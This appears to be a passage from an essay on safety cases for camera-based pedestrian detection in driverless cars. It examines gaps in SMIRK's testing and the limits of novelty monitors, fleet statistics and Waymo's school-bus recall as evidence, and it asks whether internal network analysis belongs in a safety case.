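The final test introduced new people but no new kind of surroundings, so it could not expose a detector that memorises places. A network that recognised pedestrians partly by the grass behind them could have passed. To test for this, the researchers would also have had to keep some kinds of surroundings out of the training data.

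The full-system tests have the same gap. They varied six properties of the pedestrian and the car, including distance, speed and crossing angle, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. The researchers cut these to 25 tests that still included every pair of values from any two properties. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. None of the six properties describes the background, so even running all 2,430 combinations would not have measured how much detection depends on context.

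### The construction worker

The results on the final test images look comfortable at first.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false positives only with the monitor, but the monitor multiplied the misses within 50 metres by about 18 and pushed the share of failed sequences above 1%. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must pass, but Borg and colleagues count it as met because their results use a limit of 3% for failed sequences.

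A larger problem is that the complete system exceeded the 7% limit on misses for one of the three figures, the construction worker, even though its overall miss rate was 3.2%. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The three figures followed the same scripts, so each should account for about 29,000 images at that range, which puts the miss rate for the construction worker at roughly 9%.

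The paper calls children the most troublesome group, which is true across all distances combined. But within 50 metres, where a miss matters most, the system missed only 0.8% of the images of the child.

The likely reason is that the construction worker's clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore. This difference is in the person rather than the context, but an average could hide failures against an unusual background in the same way. A requirement that applies only to pedestrians as a whole cannot rule this out.

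The same flaw can affect the estimate of remaining risk, which is an average over kinds of scene:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in the scene × miss rate in the scene)

Suppose 99.9% of a car's critical encounters happen in ordinary surroundings, where its detector misses 0.05% of pedestrians. The other 0.1% happen in unusual surroundings, where it misses 30%. The overall miss rate is 0.08%, which is within the limit of 0.1%, but a pedestrian who encounters the car in unusual surroundings has a 30% chance of going undetected.

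The average also depends on how common each kind of scene is. If the company opens a motorway route and unusual encounters rise from 0.1% to 1% of the total, the overall miss rate climbs to 0.35% with exactly the same detector. A safety case that reports only the average would have to be redone, while one that reports the miss rate for each kind of scene could be updated with the new shares. It would also have shown the 30% miss rate for unusual encounters from the beginning.

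### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

No list of scenes is complete, so a safety case must also cover what the car does when it encounters an unfamiliar one. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to about a thousand numbers and then rebuilds it. The network learned from the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a fixed threshold, the monitor treats the original as unfamiliar.

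SMIRK then does not brake, and it ignores the object for the rest of the encounter, even if later images look normal. This rule worked well against false alarms, and SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones and other shapes in the full-system tests. But a real pedestrian in front of an overturned lorry might also produce an unfamiliar image, and the same rule would then stop SMIRK from braking for her.

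A driverless car should slow down when its surroundings are unfamiliar, and the monitor that checks for this would need to run all the time. SMIRK's monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can wrongly reject a detection but cannot flag a pedestrian the detector missed.

False alarms are a much bigger problem for a monitor that runs all the time. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags just 0.1% of familiar images would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The software could wait for several flagged images in a row, but it would then respond more slowly. Novelty is also a poor guide to which images contain a missed person, as Zimmermann and colleagues found.

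The safety case should include separate evidence for a monitor. It should report how often the monitor reacts when the detector has missed someone, broken down by kind of scene, and what the car does next.

### What the fleet record can show

The strongest evidence that a driverless car is safe overall is its record on the road. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week.

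If those figures are even roughly right, context errors rarely injure pedestrians on the streets where Waymo drives. The errors may still happen without causing injuries, because another sensor may detect what the camera missed, the car may recover in time, or the pedestrian may get out of the way.

The record provides much less evidence about rare scenes, so a car could have an excellent overall record and still be dangerous in one of them. If a Waymo car meets a pedestrian on a motorway once every million miles, there would be 100 such encounters in 100 million miles. Even if none ended in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be about 3% per encounter. If the encounters were ten times rarer, the bound would be 26%.

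The miles also come from many versions of the software. The releases covered by Waymo's school-bus recall span eleven weeks, from 20 August to 5 November 2025. At 2 million miles a week, they drove about 22 million miles in total. Treating 100 million miles as evidence for the newest version assumes that no update made anything important worse.

A company can learn more from ordinary driving than from crashes alone. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can search the recording for when she first came into view and measure how long the detector took. If detection is often late on one kind of street, engineers can see the pattern before anyone gets hurt. This method works only for people the car eventually detects.

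The UN rules require serious incidents to be reported and safety-relevant data to be stored on the car. A near miss that no part of the system detected would not trigger a report by itself, so the safety case should separately explain how the manufacturer looks for undetected misses.

### Did the update work?

Developers have to re-examine part of the safety case for every new version of a detector. A 2023 draft UN resolution on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. It is hard to predict which changes to a neural network will be significant, because further training on one kind of scene can alter its behaviour in others.

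Comparing total scores before and after an update is not enough. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 100 pedestrians in the same 10,000 recorded encounters. They could have missed the same people, or the new version could have fixed 60 misses and introduced 60 others. If the 60 fixed misses were scattered across different scenes and the 60 new ones are all people beside parked lorries, the update has created a context bias without changing the miss rate. Engineers should therefore run both versions on the same recordings and examine every pedestrian that only one version detects.

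Engineers also need to test a fix in places they did not use to develop it. If they add 500 images of people on motorways to the training data, a test on the same motorways may show only that the network has learned those roads.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to establish that a fix has worked. In 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. According to the company's filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a car could yield to a bus, then drive on after its software determined that the car might be blocking the bus. The cause was therefore probably a bad decision by the software, not a failure to recognise the bus.

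Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025. By 1 December it had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, and the school district complained that the problem continued, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The agency wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). It has not said that the cars failed to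 recognise the buses, so the query is not yet evidence of context bias.

### Should a safety case look inside the network?

The argument for analysing representations is that testing leaves gaps. A test can sample only some scenes, and two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. Suppose both find all 3,000 pedestrians in a test where everyone is on a crosswalk, but one responds to heads and legs while the other also needs the stripes. Their scores are identical, but the second may fail when someone crosses elsewhere.

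Examining the detectors' internal computations could reveal the difference. If a method such as L-CRP shows that crosswalk concepts contribute heavily to one detector's scores, engineers know to test that detector next on images with the stripes removed and count its misses.

For this purpose the method doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a detector has one serious weakness somewhere in the 400 combinations of conditions from the earlier example, and the company can test only 25 of them. Choosing at random gives a 6% chance of including the weak one. Internal analysis that placed it among the 25 most suspect combinations only half the time would raise that chance to 50%. Wrong suggestions would waste some tests but do no other harm.

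Internal analysis is better suited to finding a weakness than to showing that none exists. If it suggests that the detector relies on crosswalks, a simple test can check this, but if it finds no reliance on the background, the method may have missed something. Current methods can miss a great deal. L-CRP's context score, for instance, leaves out evidence against a pedestrian, and in Gagvani and colleagues' planner, a unit's response to an edited image was a poor guide to its effect on braking. A regulator should not accept fewer tests on the basis of such evidence.

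Sceptics can go further and argue that a safety case doesn't need internal analysis. SMIRK's safety case contains the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS calls for, but doesn't explain what the detector's units respond to. The problem with the construction worker is visible in ordinary test results once someone splits them by figure. In a month, an engineer might find more weaknesses by testing new backgrounds than by tracing concepts, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same detector with the same budget.

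Developers can also cite their fleet's crash statistics, which directly measure the outcome that matters to pedestrians, whether cars hit them, regardless of what the network uses to recognise people. This is a strong argument for common situations. For rare ones, there is too little data to replace other evidence, and for a new version of the system or a new city there is none yet.

A manufacturer that relies on other sensors to detect pedestrians the camera misses has to measure how often the sensors fail together, especially in unusual surroundings. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. But the misses may not be independent, because both detectors may have learned from the same streets. If unusual surroundings make both miss the same person in just 0.1% of encounters, the combined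 miss rate is at least ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence.
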